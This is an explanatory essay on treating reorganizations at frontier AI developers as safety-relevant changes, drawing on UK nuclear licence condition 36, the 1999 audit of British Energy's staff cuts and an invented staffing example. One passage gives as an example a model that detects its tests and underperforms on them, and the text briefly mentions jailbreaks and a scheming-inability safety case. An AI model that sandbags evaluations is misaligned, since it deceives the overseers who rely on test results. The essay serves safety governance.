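# Treating organizational change at AI developers as a safety-relevant modification

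## Why a reorganization can weaken a safety argument

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, test a model and then decide whether it is safe enough to release. That decision rests on an argument that depends on people's work. Specialists run the tests and write up what the results mean, colleagues check the reasoning, and other staff watch for misuse after release and act on what they see. Suppose a developer releases a model in March based on such an argument, then in September dissolves one of the teams that wrote the argument, checked it, or watched for misuse. The model has not changed, but the argument may no longer hold, and quite possibly nobody left at the company is responsible for finding out.

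Licence condition 36 requires nuclear operators in the UK to determine, before they restructure or cut staff, whether the change could weaken their safety argument. *LC 36*, a guide from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the text of the condition. The duty grew out of two engineering ideas, the safety case and the modification.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case, roughly, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes it, somebody else reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. The system counts as unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise. Good test results alone are therefore not a safety case. A list of the best practices a developer followed isn't one either,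 because it doesn't explain why following them makes the risk acceptable.

The parts of a safety case have standard names. In ONR's *Safety cases*, another guide for inspectors, claims are assertions that the operator has to show are true, arguments are the reasoning behind them, and evidence is the facts that support them. One of ONR's examples of a claim is that nuclear fuel will contain its fission products in normal operation and in the faults an operator should anticipate. Calculations, experiments and operating records would support it. Buhl and colleagues sketch an AI counterpart, whose top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk. For illustration, they define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A lower-level claim, that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, supports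 the top claim. The evidence for it is the results of capability tests and a report from red-teamers, outside experts who attack the model to find its weaknesses.

A defeater is a reason which, if true, would undermine a claim in the safety case. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, give incomplete evidence and gaps in reasoning as examples. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for writing such cases, distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a user getting the model to do something its developer claimed it could not do. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim, which may still be true. For example, testers might discover that the model detected their tests and underperformed on them. When a developer disbands a safety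 team, usually nothing has happened to suggest that the model is dangerous, so the claim has not been rebutted, but it may have lost part of its support.

Operators are supposed to keep a safety case current from design through decommissioning. The regulator ONR expects regular updates and a full review about every ten years, which should cover changes to the organization's structure and resources and their cumulative effect. The usual cautionary example is the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 service personnel. According to the review that ONR summarizes, operators at the RAF's Kinloss base did not know that the aircraft's original safety case existed, and the complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at the contractor BAE Systems. ONR rewrote its guidance this year, and *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*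 (2026) lists as one aim that operators should actively use their safety cases rather than produce them mainly to satisfy a process.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize most AI safety cases for arguing for safety at the moment of deployment and giving little attention to the rest of the system's life. Developers can also weaken their commitment to keep safety cases current. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks how developers' safety policies change between versions, records an edit in which a safety case that "will be updated" through red-teaming became safety cases that "may be updated if deemed necessary", which makes updates depend on someone judging them necessary.

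A company that relies on a safety case to justify keeping a model in service has reason to check whether the case still holds, even if it is unclear how much safety cases achieve in general. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though practitioners mostly think they do, and critics have long argued that they can give false assurance.

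### From changing the plant to changing the organization

A modification is a change to a system that somebody has already assessed, and the engineering rule is to assess the change before making it. ONR's *LC22* explains that the UK nuclear licence defines a modification as "any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases", including repairs. Before work starts, the operator classifies the proposed change by its significance for safety, writes down why it is safe, and sends the more significant proposals to independent reviewers. ONR can order the work to stop.

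A change that could substantially increase radiological risk if poorly conceived or carried out may belong in the top category. Even a sensible proposal can therefore receive the heaviest scrutiny.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the same procedure to organizational changes. Its 2022 safety guide, *Modifications to Nuclear Power Plants*, divides modifications that might affect safety into changes to the plant's configuration and changes to the operating organization, including its structure and resources. The operator must analyze organizational changes in advance too if they might affect safety, and should confirm through an independent internal review that they will not compromise supervision and control. IAEA's *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (2003), a report for boards and senior executives, had already compared organizational changes with engineering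 changes.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote in *Organisational change and major accident hazards* that in its experience companies often analyzed organizational changes less thoroughly than plant changes. It thought this was because companies understood the effects of organizational changes less well and lacked accepted methods for analyzing them. Its example is the chemical firm Hickson & Welch, where fires killed five employees in 1992 during the cleaning of a vessel that held potentially unstable sludge. After a recent reorganization, the job had been organized by inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked area manager. The reorganization changed who handled the sludge and how much attention their manager could spare, and an engineer who inspected only the vessel would have missed both changes. One accident cannot show how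 often this happens, and HSE adds that reorganizing is often a chance to improve safety.

### Three ways the change can matter

A developer can lose the people who produced its evidence. Their test results still hold for a fixed model under fixed conditions, but the company loses the ability to defend or extend them. Evaluations involve many small judgments, such as how hard to push the model, which odd outputs to dismiss, and when to stop. HSE warns that important knowledge of this kind often goes unrecorded at industrial sites and disappears unless someone makes a specific effort to capture it. When a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) circulates, the remaining staff may have to judge without that knowledge whether the old tests covered it.

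The people who approved the release may not understand the safety case well enough to help. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions for testing whether a decision-maker has grasped a safety case. In one of them, the decision-maker has accepted a risk in deference to the technical team and then learns that the team did not adequately understand it either. An executive who relied on a team in this way could discover this only with help from that team or a competent successor. A reorganization can also remove critics inside the company. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that a developer appoint internal challengers, experts who had no direct part in building the case, to look for defeaters that its writers missed. Good records can reduce the harm. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard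 form for recording each defeater, the reasons for including or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind that judgment, so that a later reviewer can see when the context has changed. ONR treats any significant change in who is responsible for a safety case as important to safety in itself, and expects a formal handover in which the new owner accepts the responsibility.

A reorganization can also take staff away from a safeguard that has to keep running. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant monitors how people use the model and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. If that person leaves and nobody else reads the flags, the safety case describes a safeguard that no longer exists. This makes a premise of the argument false, rather than only reducing confidence in it. The premise may also be false in effect if someone fills the post but has taken on two other jobs,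 which is roughly what went wrong at Hickson & Welch.

Finally, the authority to delay or stop a release can pass to someone with other incentives. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews the results of safety evaluations and informs release decisions. If a company gave such a council's role to an executive whose bonus depended on launch dates, the same test results might lead to a different decision. This is the hardest of the changes to assess, because the new decision-maker may turn out to be more cautious than the old one despite those incentives, and outsiders seldom see when someone could have stopped a release. Still, a safety case that promises future action ("we will stop if...") depends on a person who is able and willing to take it.

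How much a reorganization weakens a safety argument depends on what the argument rests on. If the argument is that a model cannot do serious harm, the staffing of the monitoring team hardly matters, though someone still has to notice when the claim stops being true. Once a model is capable enough that its developer argues from safeguards, the argument also depends on the people who operate them. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the more capable a system is, the more it may need a safe organization around it, whereas earlier writers on AI safety cases implied that arguments from an organization's culture suit only systems of low capability. They argue this without data, but it seems right wherever humans have to watch the model, interpret warnings or intervene.

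### Unsafe, or in need of another look

To show that a reorganization made a system unsafe, a critic needs evidence that risk went up, which is difficult to get inside the company and close to impossible to get outside it. Showing that the safety argument must be checked again is easier, because the critic needs evidence only that the reorganization affected something the argument relied on. Public disputes over a disbanded safety team tend to confuse these two claims, with critics calling the company reckless, the company answering that nothing bad has happened, and neither side asking whether anyone has reviewed the safety case.

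A reassessment trigger is an event that obliges a developer or operator to check whether its safety argument still holds. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has technical triggers. It leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks), and another for further training that uses over a tenth of the original computing power. Once the model has passed these margins, the developer must prepare a new safety case because the old argument no longer covers the model, even if the model has not become dangerous. An organizational trigger would work the same way. The sketch has none, although its argument depends on a member of staff who reads the flags.

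AI companies reorganize so often that if every departure triggered a full review, the reviews would soon turn into paperwork. IAEA's procedure therefore starts with an initial assessment. If this clearly shows that the change will have no adverse consequences for safety, further assessment might not be necessary, so the review could be short for most changes. Every change still needs that initial assessment, and whoever does it has to know what the safety case relied on, which is a problem if the people who knew have just left. Waiting for the next scheduled review would not work well either, at least on the nuclear industry's ten-year timetable, because developers offer a model to customers for far less time than that. Some changes also happen without an announcement. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* points out that even an apparently static organization changes as its workforce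 ages.

Most frontier developers' public commitments are in a different kind of document, the frontier safety framework, which sets out the safeguards and decisions that particular capabilities or risks call for. As of October 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish one and four had done so, according to Buhl and colleagues. A framework applies to all of a developer's frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system and must also explain why following the framework keeps risk acceptable. If a reorganization removes the staff who carry out the framework, it may therefore weaken the safety argument for every model the company has in service.

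Ten cases help to show whether AI developers should treat such changes as triggers. Four concern nuclear practice or its use on AI. The 1999 audit of staff cuts at British Energy shows what examining a shrinking operator can reveal, licence condition 36 is an example of a working procedure, and the international guidance written after electricity markets opened to competition shows how far other countries saw the same problem. Readers can use Google DeepMind's published safety case, which outsiders have examined in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), to trace which claims depend on particular safety roles. The other six cases concern AI companies and the people who try to hold them to account. OpenAI's loss of two safety teams in 2024, and the mergers and moves of teams at OpenAI and Google in 2026, can be used to test whether a change on an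 organization chart can be tied to a particular safety argument. Changes of board, ownership and corporate form at OpenAI and Anthropic can affect who can stop a release. Handing safety work to AI systems and outside firms can affect whether a developer can still judge work it no longer does itself. The last two cases cover what laws and company frameworks already require when a developer reorganizes, and how much of a developer's safety capacity (its people, skills, authority, computing resources and time for safety work) outsiders can track.

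## British Energy after privatization: the 1999 audit of staff cuts

The British government sold the nuclear generator British Energy to private investors in 1996, and three months later the company announced it would cut about a quarter of its staff. In 1999 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor as safety regulator, sent a team to check whether the company could still meet its licence requirements. NII published the audit in January 2000. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, filed a copy with the US nuclear regulator because British Energy half-owned a company that was buying US reactors.

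NII had already inspected British Energy's procedures for managing the cuts and found them broadly sound. The audit shows what happened when the company used them.

### From sale to audit

British Energy had eight nuclear power stations, seven with advanced gas-cooled reactors and one, Sizewell B, with a pressurized water reactor. According to the National Audit Office's *Risk Management* (2004), they generated about a fifth of the electricity used in England and Wales and half of that used in Scotland. Two subsidiaries ran the stations and held the licences. Nuclear Electric had six stations in England, and Scottish Nuclear had two in Scotland. In January 1999 they were renamed British Energy Generation Limited and British Energy Generation (UK) Limited, but this section uses the old names because they are easier to tell apart. Before licensing the subsidiaries in 1996, NII was satisfied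 that both had enough people. It also decided to review later the staffing in certain specialist areas and how much work went to contractors.

The Independent's *British Energy under fire over 1,400 job cuts* reported that the company planned to cut 1,460 jobs over three years, leaving 4,800. The cuts would remove 800 operating jobs and 660 support jobs, with 450 of the losses at Barnwood, the company's center in Gloucestershire. A spokeswoman said there was no question of compromising safety. A comment piece, The Independent's *British Energy runs flat out to stand still*, called the cuts modest compared with those at National Power, a privatized fossil-fuel generator that had cut 70% of its staff. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (2000), Parliament's official record, just over 1,000 jobs had gone by January 2000. The published audit contains no headcounts, so it is unclear how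 many of those jobs involved safety work.

Each subsidiary ran its own program of staff cuts, Vision 2000 at Nuclear Electric and Route 21 at Scottish Nuclear. Each also had a management of change process, a procedure for screening, justifying, carrying out and reviewing changes. NII inspected these processes in 1997 and early 1998, and the companies amended them in response. NII concluded that the processes should leave enough staff for safety if applied rigorously, but it had doubts about applying them where staffing was already thin. It planned to return in late 1998.

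British Energy proposed merging its two subsidiaries' technical staff and managers into one team by January 1, 1999, operating that way for a trial period, and then applying to become a single licensee. Late in the talks, it disclosed that commercial obstacles had made a single licence unattractive, possibly for years, but it still wanted to merge the teams on the same date. One team would then serve two licensees, which nobody had tried in the UK nuclear industry. NII agreed to integration at board level and in some functions that did not matter for safety, but withheld agreement to the rest until it had done an audit.

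NII had other reasons for concern by then. The companies had submitted periodic safety reviews of doubtful quality and had fallen behind on modifications promised in those reviews. They could not commit to longer-term research, and some of their technical advice was poor. Inspectors had followed up each problem separately until there were enough to suggest a common cause. Problems like these, rather than accidents, are roughly what one would expect to see first if specialists had too much to do.

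### How the inspectors worked

The main team had eleven nuclear inspectors. They started at Nuclear Electric in March 1999, moved to Scottish Nuclear in April, and visited the main contractors in May. They interviewed more than 250 people in confidence, including everyone at some levels of the two companies, and checked what they heard against company documents. Several of the inspectors had taken part in the earlier inspections. This time the team concentrated on the results of the cuts rather than the procedure for making them.

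That summer, the Sunday Times reported from a leaked draft of the audit that Sizewell might have nobody qualified to deal with a severe accident. British Energy called this "nonsense", according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The company said that its licence required it to keep the resources to handle emergencies, and that the draft was about technical support staff, not staffing at particular stations. Mike Low, the managing director of British Energy Generation, expected the final version to be "far more balanced".

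The final version was less detailed than the draft. Campaigners who had both documents thought it confirmed the draft's conclusions but left out much of the reasoning, and they kept quoting the draft. Their quotations include figures that NII never published. But the campaigners opposed the company, and they were quoting a text that NII had not finished checking with the company.

### Cutting staff on a forecast

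Both programs assumed that a private company would have less work to do, for example because it would modify its plant less often. Nuclear Electric's slogan was "doing less, with less". Its overall workload did not fall, but it cut the staff anyway and filled the gaps with contractors, some of whom had just left with severance pay. The remaining staff then had to supervise the contractors on top of their own work. The inspectors judged that the cuts had gone too far in some areas.

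Scottish Nuclear was more careful. It required people to stay in post until their work had gone, and the inspectors found that it had kept to this. Its planned workload fell nearly as much as predicted, but it had badly underestimated the unplanned work of running a power station, and some of its staff became overloaded too. A company can therefore meet a sensible condition in full and still be short of people if the condition covers only planned work.

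Neither company could tell how short of staff it was, because employees were not recording all their hours. The records already showed some people working a lot of overtime, so the true position must have been worse. The Citizens Awareness Network (2000), a group opposing British Energy's American purchases, quoted the draft audit as putting overtime in one engineering branch at up to 25% above standard hours, with higher peaks. Nuclear Information and Resource Service's *British Energy, Amergen and U.S. Nuclear Safety* gave a figure of 60% for some divisions. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the 60% was the share of staff who worked overtime. The published audit has no percentages. Its main point about overtime, which doesn't depend on them, is that a company has no sound basis for deciding how many staff it can lose if it doesn't know how many hours they work.

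### One expert left

Nuclear Electric had not defined the minimum range of skills it had to keep to meet its duties as a licensee, which the inspectors had expected it to do. It was cutting staff without knowing where it had to stop, and in several specialties only one expert remained. Some specialists had since left for other jobs, and the company struggled to find replacements who knew the nuclear industry.

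Scottish Nuclear had a register of posts that needed suitably qualified and experienced people, with the names of those who could fill them. The inspectors liked the idea but found gaps in the register. It had no formal criteria for judging whether someone's experience was adequate, and no procedure for removing people who had stopped practicing a skill. In some technical areas the register listed only contractors, and in at least one it listed nobody. The company aimed to have two people for every post, at least one of them an employee, which NII regarded as a bare minimum.

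According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, the leaked draft listed the subjects with only one expert, including graphite, fire, radiation chemistry and criticality (the control of nuclear chain reactions), and said that nobody covered severe accidents. The published audit has no such list, but its recommendations fit the group's account fairly well. It recommended that Nuclear Electric strengthen its expertise in criticality, graphite and severe accidents, put more resources into fire protection, and "recover" its in-house capability in radiation chemistry. These recommendations do not confirm that the company had no severe-accident expert, much less that no one at Sizewell could handle an emergency.

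The cuts had also stretched the staff who checked other people's work for mistakes. Nuclear Electric had a safety division separate from the engineers who wrote its safety cases, and NII praised this arrangement. Yet in several recommendations, NII asked the company to give that division enough staff to carry out independent assessments and monitor the management-of-change process. In a passage of the draft that the Citizens Awareness Network quoted, the inspectors wrote that the division's assessment branch was too busy to investigate why safety cases were poor or to check how stations had carried out modifications. If that is right, the company had weakened its own ability to detect the effects of the cuts.

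### How the enablers failed

At Nuclear Electric, staff who volunteered for severance were supposed to stay until the company had met specific preconditions, called enablers. The main ones were that the person's work had ended or that the role was no longer needed. In exceptional cases, managers could use other measures instead, such as postponing work, reassigning duties or hiring a contractor. The inspectors found that these exceptions had tended to become the norm.

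Managers also loosened the enablers. "Provide a trained replacement before release" became "provide training", which set no deadline and did not require anyone to be ready to take over. The company could then let the person go with the commitment still open, and inspectors found commitments still not signed off long after the person had left. In other cases managers signed the forms only after the departure, to justify it, although the company had not met all the enablers. Scottish Nuclear had loosened enablers in the same way, despite its care about workload.

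The inspectors had checked only a small sample of records, so they could not say how common this was. They wrote that the sample gave them no confidence that the company had followed the procedure rigorously. They also questioned the design of a process that could leave only one person with a scarce skill. If the company has set no minimum for the group, a process that considers departures one at a time will probably do this eventually, because each request looks much like the previous one and no single departure breaks a rule.

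The planned merger had similar weaknesses. British Energy had drawn up the new structure and chosen the managers, but few staff below senior level knew what extra duties they would have. Most work programs also left no time for the extra demands, such as travel between the offices in Gloucester and East Kilbride, near Glasgow. Each licensee was also legally required to control its own stations, and it was doubtful whether a licensee could do so while relying on advice from the other's staff. British Energy had already combined the two companies' civil and electrical engineers, and NII had not objected. NII looked closely at what sharing staff meant for the licences only when the company proposed to do it on a much larger scale.

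### A halt without an accident

NII told both companies to stop their planned staff cuts until they could show that their forecasts of work were reliable and that their management-of-change processes would not harm safety. It made 103 recommendations and gave the companies four weeks to produce action plans. It also told them to review their management-of-change processes urgently, define and staff the skills they needed, and write policies on when to use contractors. In a few recommendations, NII asked for something close to a safety case for a reorganization. Nuclear Electric had to reconsider disbanding a branch that supported its stations and justify its decision. It had to make "a robust safety case" before moving its industrial safety inspectors into the occupational health group. It also had to ensure that cuts in its information management department did not weaken its response to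 emergencies.

NII did all this while stating that the problems, though significant over the medium to long term, did not challenge the immediate safety of the stations. Its inspectors also found that the experienced staff were of a uniformly high standard, saw no sign that anyone was suppressing safety concerns, and noted that managers had sometimes argued successfully for smaller cuts. Some groups thought the cuts had made them more efficient. The draft may have been harsher. A press release from the Nuclear Information and Resource Service quoted it as describing a widespread attitude that threats to electricity output came first and that less immediate safety work could wait. NII may have dropped this because the company showed it to be unfair, or it may have softened the wording, but the published text does not show which.

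The audit does not show that the cuts caused accidents. NII recommended that Scottish Nuclear review incidents from the period of the cuts to establish whether a loss of corporate memory had played a part, so NII evidently did not know. The Citizens Awareness Network claimed that British Energy had too few staff to respond adequately when Hunterston B, one of the Scottish stations, lost power in December 1998, but the published audit contains no such finding. Hansard records 78 interruptions to production from unplanned shutdowns in 1999. That figure covers all 35 reactors in Great Britain, including those of other operators, and without earlier years for comparison, it cannot show what effect the cuts had.

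The evidence that British Energy had lost capability is better, though not perfect. Interviewees who feared for their jobs had a reason to stress how overworked they were, but the gaps in the register and the late signatures were there in the files. NII had no earlier measurement to compare with, and one of its aims was to create a baseline for judging later changes. Staff numbers had also been falling before the sale, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came after it. Private ownership was not clearly to blame either. According to Nuclear Engineering International, chief inspector Laurence Williams told a parliamentary committee that state-owned nuclear companies were under the same pressure to cut staff.

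Cutting staff does not necessarily make a nuclear operator less safe. Nuclear Engineering International quoted Shirley Jackson, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as saying that the safest plants were also the best economic performers, and that what mattered was how a company became lean. The audit is consistent with this, since most of its criticisms concern how British Energy made the cuts.

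The audit shows that approving a procedure for change is a poor substitute for checking its results. NII reviewed the companies' processes, had them improved, and found them generally acceptable. Little more than a year later, it found that people had left before their replacements were ready. NII needed a large team, access to staff at every level, and the paperwork for individual departures to discover this. An outsider who knew only that a thousand jobs had gone could not have worked out which specialties had only one person left.

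NII was able to stop the cuts by showing that the companies could no longer vouch for their own staffing, without first proving that the stations had become dangerous. After the leak, it said that the stations were operating within acceptable safety cases, but that it had to anticipate declining standards: "We cannot afford to wait until it is too late." By the time the audit came out, NII had added licence condition 36, on organizational change, to every nuclear site licence.

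### After the audit

The companies took years to address the audit's recommendations. *The strategy of closure*, in Nuclear Engineering International, summarized a later progress report. By then NII had closed six of the 103 recommendations and was assessing the companies' evidence on seven more. The companies were carrying out their proposals on 46, were still discussing the scope of the work on 14, and had yet to propose anything on the other 30. NII had expected a slow start because it wanted evidence that each change worked before closing a recommendation. Williams said progress was slower than he would have liked but not unreasonable, and he did not expect NII to close all the recommendations much before the end of 2002.

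By then the companies had reviewed their skills from the bottom up and set up a common register. The new process required contingency plans and senior management approval for subjects that few people covered. A new policy required managers to consider reasons not to use a contractor, such as the need to keep a skill in-house. The companies also reported that their workload had finally fallen to the level on which they had based the original cuts.

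The hold on cuts to safety-related staff was still in force, so the companies could not make the cuts needed to show that their process for managing them worked. To address this, NII and the companies were discussing an arrangement in which NII would restrict only safety-related changes that reduced staff. Other changes, including safety-related ones without job losses, could go ahead.

British Energy's finances failed first. According to the National Audit Office, wholesale electricity prices fell by about 40%, when the company could have coped with a fall of 10 to 15%. Its fuel contracts required payments that rose with inflation regardless of electricity prices. It kept paying dividends until July 2002. That September its directors said it was no longer clear that the company could meet its liabilities, and the government lent it up to £410 million. The company completed a government-backed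 restructuring in January 2005, according to the National Audit Office's *The restructuring of British Energy*. During 2002 NII had worked with the government on a plan for running the stations safely if British Energy became insolvent. The 1999 audit had recommended that the company prepare for its contractors going out of business, but had made no recommendation about the company itself going out of business.

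## UK licence condition 36: how a nuclear operator must assess its own reorganization

British Energy had a procedure for managing staff cuts, and its managers worked around it. Licence condition 36 made such a procedure a legal duty at every licensed nuclear site in the UK, and it lets the regulator stop a change. ONR gives the current text, whose six clauses come to this:

1. The licensee, the company that holds the site licence, must have enough money and people to operate the site safely.
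2. It must set up and follow adequate arrangements for controlling any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety.
3. It must submit for approval whichever parts of those arrangements ONR specifies.
4. It may not alter the approved parts unless ONR approves the alteration.
5. The arrangements must classify changes by their significance for safety and require documents that justify the safety of each proposed change. Where appropriate, those documents go to ONR.
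6. If ONR directs the licensee to halt a change, it must stop, and it may not start again without ONR's consent.

Under ONR's *Licence condition handbook*, "safety" means the safety of people on or off the site, and a direction from ONR must be in writing. The condition applies to the whole company, so inspectors can examine decisions made at headquarters as well as at the site.

Each licensee writes its own procedure. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors, sets out what the regulator expects the procedure to contain. The industry has its own manual, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), which a working group of nuclear companies wrote with ONR's participation. Neither document is law, and a company can use another method that it can defend. In practice, most of the detail in these procedures comes from the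 two guides, because ONR tells inspectors to accept arrangements consistent with the industry's guidance.

### From proposal to close-out

A manager who wants to reorganize starts from the nuclear baseline, a justified record of the structure, roles, staffing and skills the company needs to manage safety. The Safety Directors Forum calls this baseline a significant part of the "safety case for the organisation". The manager then makes a first judgment, called the screening assessment, of how the proposal could affect nuclear safety. The company records this assessment in a change register, which lists all its proposed organizational changes.

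The company then classifies the change by the harm it could do if badly conceived or carried out, before counting any mitigation. This matters because nearly every proposal comes with reassurances. A manager who wants to replace engineers with contractors, for example, will probably expect the contractors to do the work just as well. If the company classified the change on that assumption, it would look minor, and nobody would examine closely whether the assumption was realistic. A qualified person who is independent of the proposal should therefore check the classification.

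The licensee must then assess the risks of both the new organization and the transition to it. A sensible new structure can fail during the transition if people leave before their successors are ready, or if the reorganization takes up the time of the staff who keep the plant safe. The industry's checklist of risks includes dependence on a single expert, loss of corporate memory, growing reliance on contractors, broken working relationships and fatigue from too many changes. For complicated changes, some licensees use a hazard and operability study, a method engineers use to look for hazards in a plant. An independent chair leads people from the affected groups through a list of keywords, and they work out what could go wrong under each.

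ONR thinks a company is often unlikely to assess a reorganization adequately unless it consults the staff affected, because many of them know things about their work that nobody else does. They have an interest in the outcome, but the company's records may not include what they know, as with the unrecorded hours at British Energy.

The assessment should identify enablers, which are preconditions of the kind that British Energy's managers had loosened. An implementation plan then assigns each enabler to someone, and a qualified person confirms that they are all complete before letting the change proceed. The plan can also include hold points, where the change stops until there is evidence that the previous stage went well, and periods of "shadow working" to test the new arrangement before it takes over. If the potential consequences are serious, the company may need to keep the change reversible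 for a while.

ONR prefers to monitor progress with leading indicators, such as overtime, completed training and maintenance backlogs, rather than accident rates. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a company could lose a great deal of capability before its accident rate rose.

Changes with higher stakes get more independent challenge. For the most significant changes, the company should take advice from its nuclear safety committee, and its board or executives should follow the change to completion. If months pass between approval and implementation, the company has to check that the assessment is still valid, since other changes may have undermined its assumptions.

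The company closes the change only when it has completed the actions and updated the baseline. According to the Safety Directors Forum, some licensees also review the change, usually within six months, and ask staff how their roles and workloads have changed. A company that skips this review may plan its next reorganization on the false assumption that the last one worked. Senior managers should also review the whole register from time to time, because changes that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination.

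### The four categories

ONR illustrates the classification with four categories. Licensees may draw the lines differently, and ONR expects few proposals to reach the top category.

| Category | What could happen if the change went badly | ONR's examples | What ONR expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major reduction in safety standards, with possible effects on and off the site | Sale or merger of the licensee; large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a function significant for nuclear safety | The licensee submits the proposal in writing and waits for ONR's formal agreement |
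| 2 | A significant reduction that could affect much or all of a site | A significant cut to a team with an environment, health and safety role; a change to a whole department; new shift patterns | The licensee gives ONR at least 20 working days' written notice, and waits for agreement if ONR decides to review the proposal |
| 3 | A minor reduction that could affect one plant, department or business unit | A small cut to a team; a transfer of responsibilities between departments | The licensee writes a justification and enters the change in its register, which ONR can sample |
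| 4 | Little or no effect | A cut to a team with little or no environment, health and safety role; staff leaving at the end of a project | The licensee enters the change in its register, which ONR can sample |

ONR can also ask to review a Category 3 or 4 change on the register, and the licensee should then wait for ONR's agreement. ONR expects a licensee planning redundancies to tell it before the legally required consultation with staff begins.

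### Agreement without a legal power

The requirement to get ONR's agreement before carrying out a particular change comes from "derived powers", which the licensee writes into its own arrangements with ONR's agreement, and not from any of the condition's six clauses. ONR describes these powers as administrative arrangements with no formal legal basis. They can provide for agreement, notification, acknowledgement or specification, but not for approval, consent or direction. ONR's powers to approve arrangements and to order a halt are primary powers, which it holds under the licence condition itself.

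Under ONR's guidance to inspectors, a licensee's arrangements can be adequate without derived powers, but they should also state that no Category 1 change will go ahead without ONR's agreement. These two positions fit together a little awkwardly, though the difference may not matter much in practice. A licensee that ignored its own rule would presumably breach clause 2, which requires it to follow its arrangements, and ONR could order a halt under clause 6. ONR expects to use that power rarely and to settle most disagreements by discussion.

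In 2017 the operator of Sellafield, a large nuclear site in northwest England, published a plan to transform the organization, including how it delivered work across the site. According to ONR's *Sellafield inspection of changes to work delivery arrangements pilot study at HLWP* (2019), the operator agreed not to start the site-wide change without ONR's permission, and ONR inspected a pilot to help decide whether to grant it.

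### Rules for hard cases

A company has to presume a change could affect safety unless it can show otherwise. Without this presumption, a manager could avoid the procedure by failing to think of a risk.

A like-for-like replacement of one person need not trigger the procedure, because a separate licence condition already requires people in safety roles to be suitably qualified and experienced. The exemption ends when several changes happen in the same area, or when a replacement alters who is responsible for what. Long absences and vacancies can also trigger the procedure. The Safety Directors Forum cites ONR's suggestion that an absence of more than four weeks counts as long-term. It also concedes that when someone resigns at short notice, the company may be unable to approve an assessment before they leave. Because a company cannot schedule resignations as it can redundancies, it has to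 rely on trained successors when people resign.

The procedure also covers the board and executives. ONR warns that a sale or merger can leave a board with too little nuclear expertise to understand what safety requires. It also gives the example of a company that downgrades its head of safety, so that the person no longer sits on the board or executive and the board loses independent, authoritative advice. A count of safety staff would not show this change, because nobody has left.

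Some decisions that affect a licensee come from its owner. Before Sizewell C received its licence, a shareholders' agreement gave a holding company control of key safety and security policies, and ONR required that control to pass to the applicant. ONR also examined a reorganization at the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that owns Sellafield, and found a lack of clarity in how the authority was managing the change. The licensee remains responsible for safety whatever its owner decides, so it must assess how those decisions will affect it.

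Salami slicing means splitting a large change into small ones so that each escapes the scrutiny the whole would get. ONR tells inspectors to look for it in the register, where it may appear as a run of similar entries. A company may still divide a large reorganization into manageable parts if it first writes an overarching proposal that covers the combined risk and the points where the parts meet. If the overarching proposal has a category, the company must justify giving any part a lower one. A change on the border between two categories goes into the higher one.

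### An invented example: twelve assessors become seven

Suppose a company that runs several reactors has twelve people who assess safety cases before its stations modify their plant. Each has about 200 working days a year for this, so the team can do 2,400 days of work a year, and according to its records it does 2,300. A director proposes to cut the team to seven and send 900 days of routine assessment to a contractor. That leaves 1,400 days of work, which is all that seven people can do.

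The director suggests Category 3 because the contractor will fill the gap. The independent checker rejects this because the contractor is a mitigation, and mitigations don't count at this stage. Without the contractor, the company would lose five of the twelve people who check its safety cases. A significant cut to a safety team belongs in Category 2, but large-scale outsourcing of a safety function belongs in Category 1. The case is borderline, so the company chooses Category 1 and asks for ONR's formal agreement.

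The risk assessment then shows that the director failed to count the time needed to specify the contractor's work, check it and take responsibility for it, which the industry calls being an intelligent customer. If this takes one day for every five days of contracted work, it adds 180 days a year. The team then has 1,580 days of work and needs eight people. Briefing the contractor will take another 120 days in the first six months. The assessment also shows that one of the team's two criticality specialists wants to leave, a problem that isn't visible in the totals.

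The revised plan has two stages. Two people leave at the start, and the remaining ten can supply 1,000 days of work over the next six months, when 910 are needed. After a hold point, two more leave, and the remaining eight can supply 800 days over the following six months, when 790 are needed. Because the second margin is only ten days, the company tracks overtime, the number of modifications awaiting assessment, and the share of the contractor's reports that it has to send back. If any of these gets worse, the second pair stays.

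The first enabler requires that, before anyone leaves, the contractor completes three trial assessments and the team repeats them independently and finds them adequate. The second requires a named successor to pass the company's competence assessment before the criticality specialist leaves. Wording the second enabler as "provide training in criticality" would repeat British Energy's mistake.

In this example, the procedure saves one post and delays two departures, but it doesn't forbid the cut. If the company had handled the proposal as five separate departures, each would have been Category 3 because it was a small reduction in a team. ONR would have received no notice, and would have learned of the cut only if an inspector had opened the register and connected the five entries.

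### Burden and paperwork

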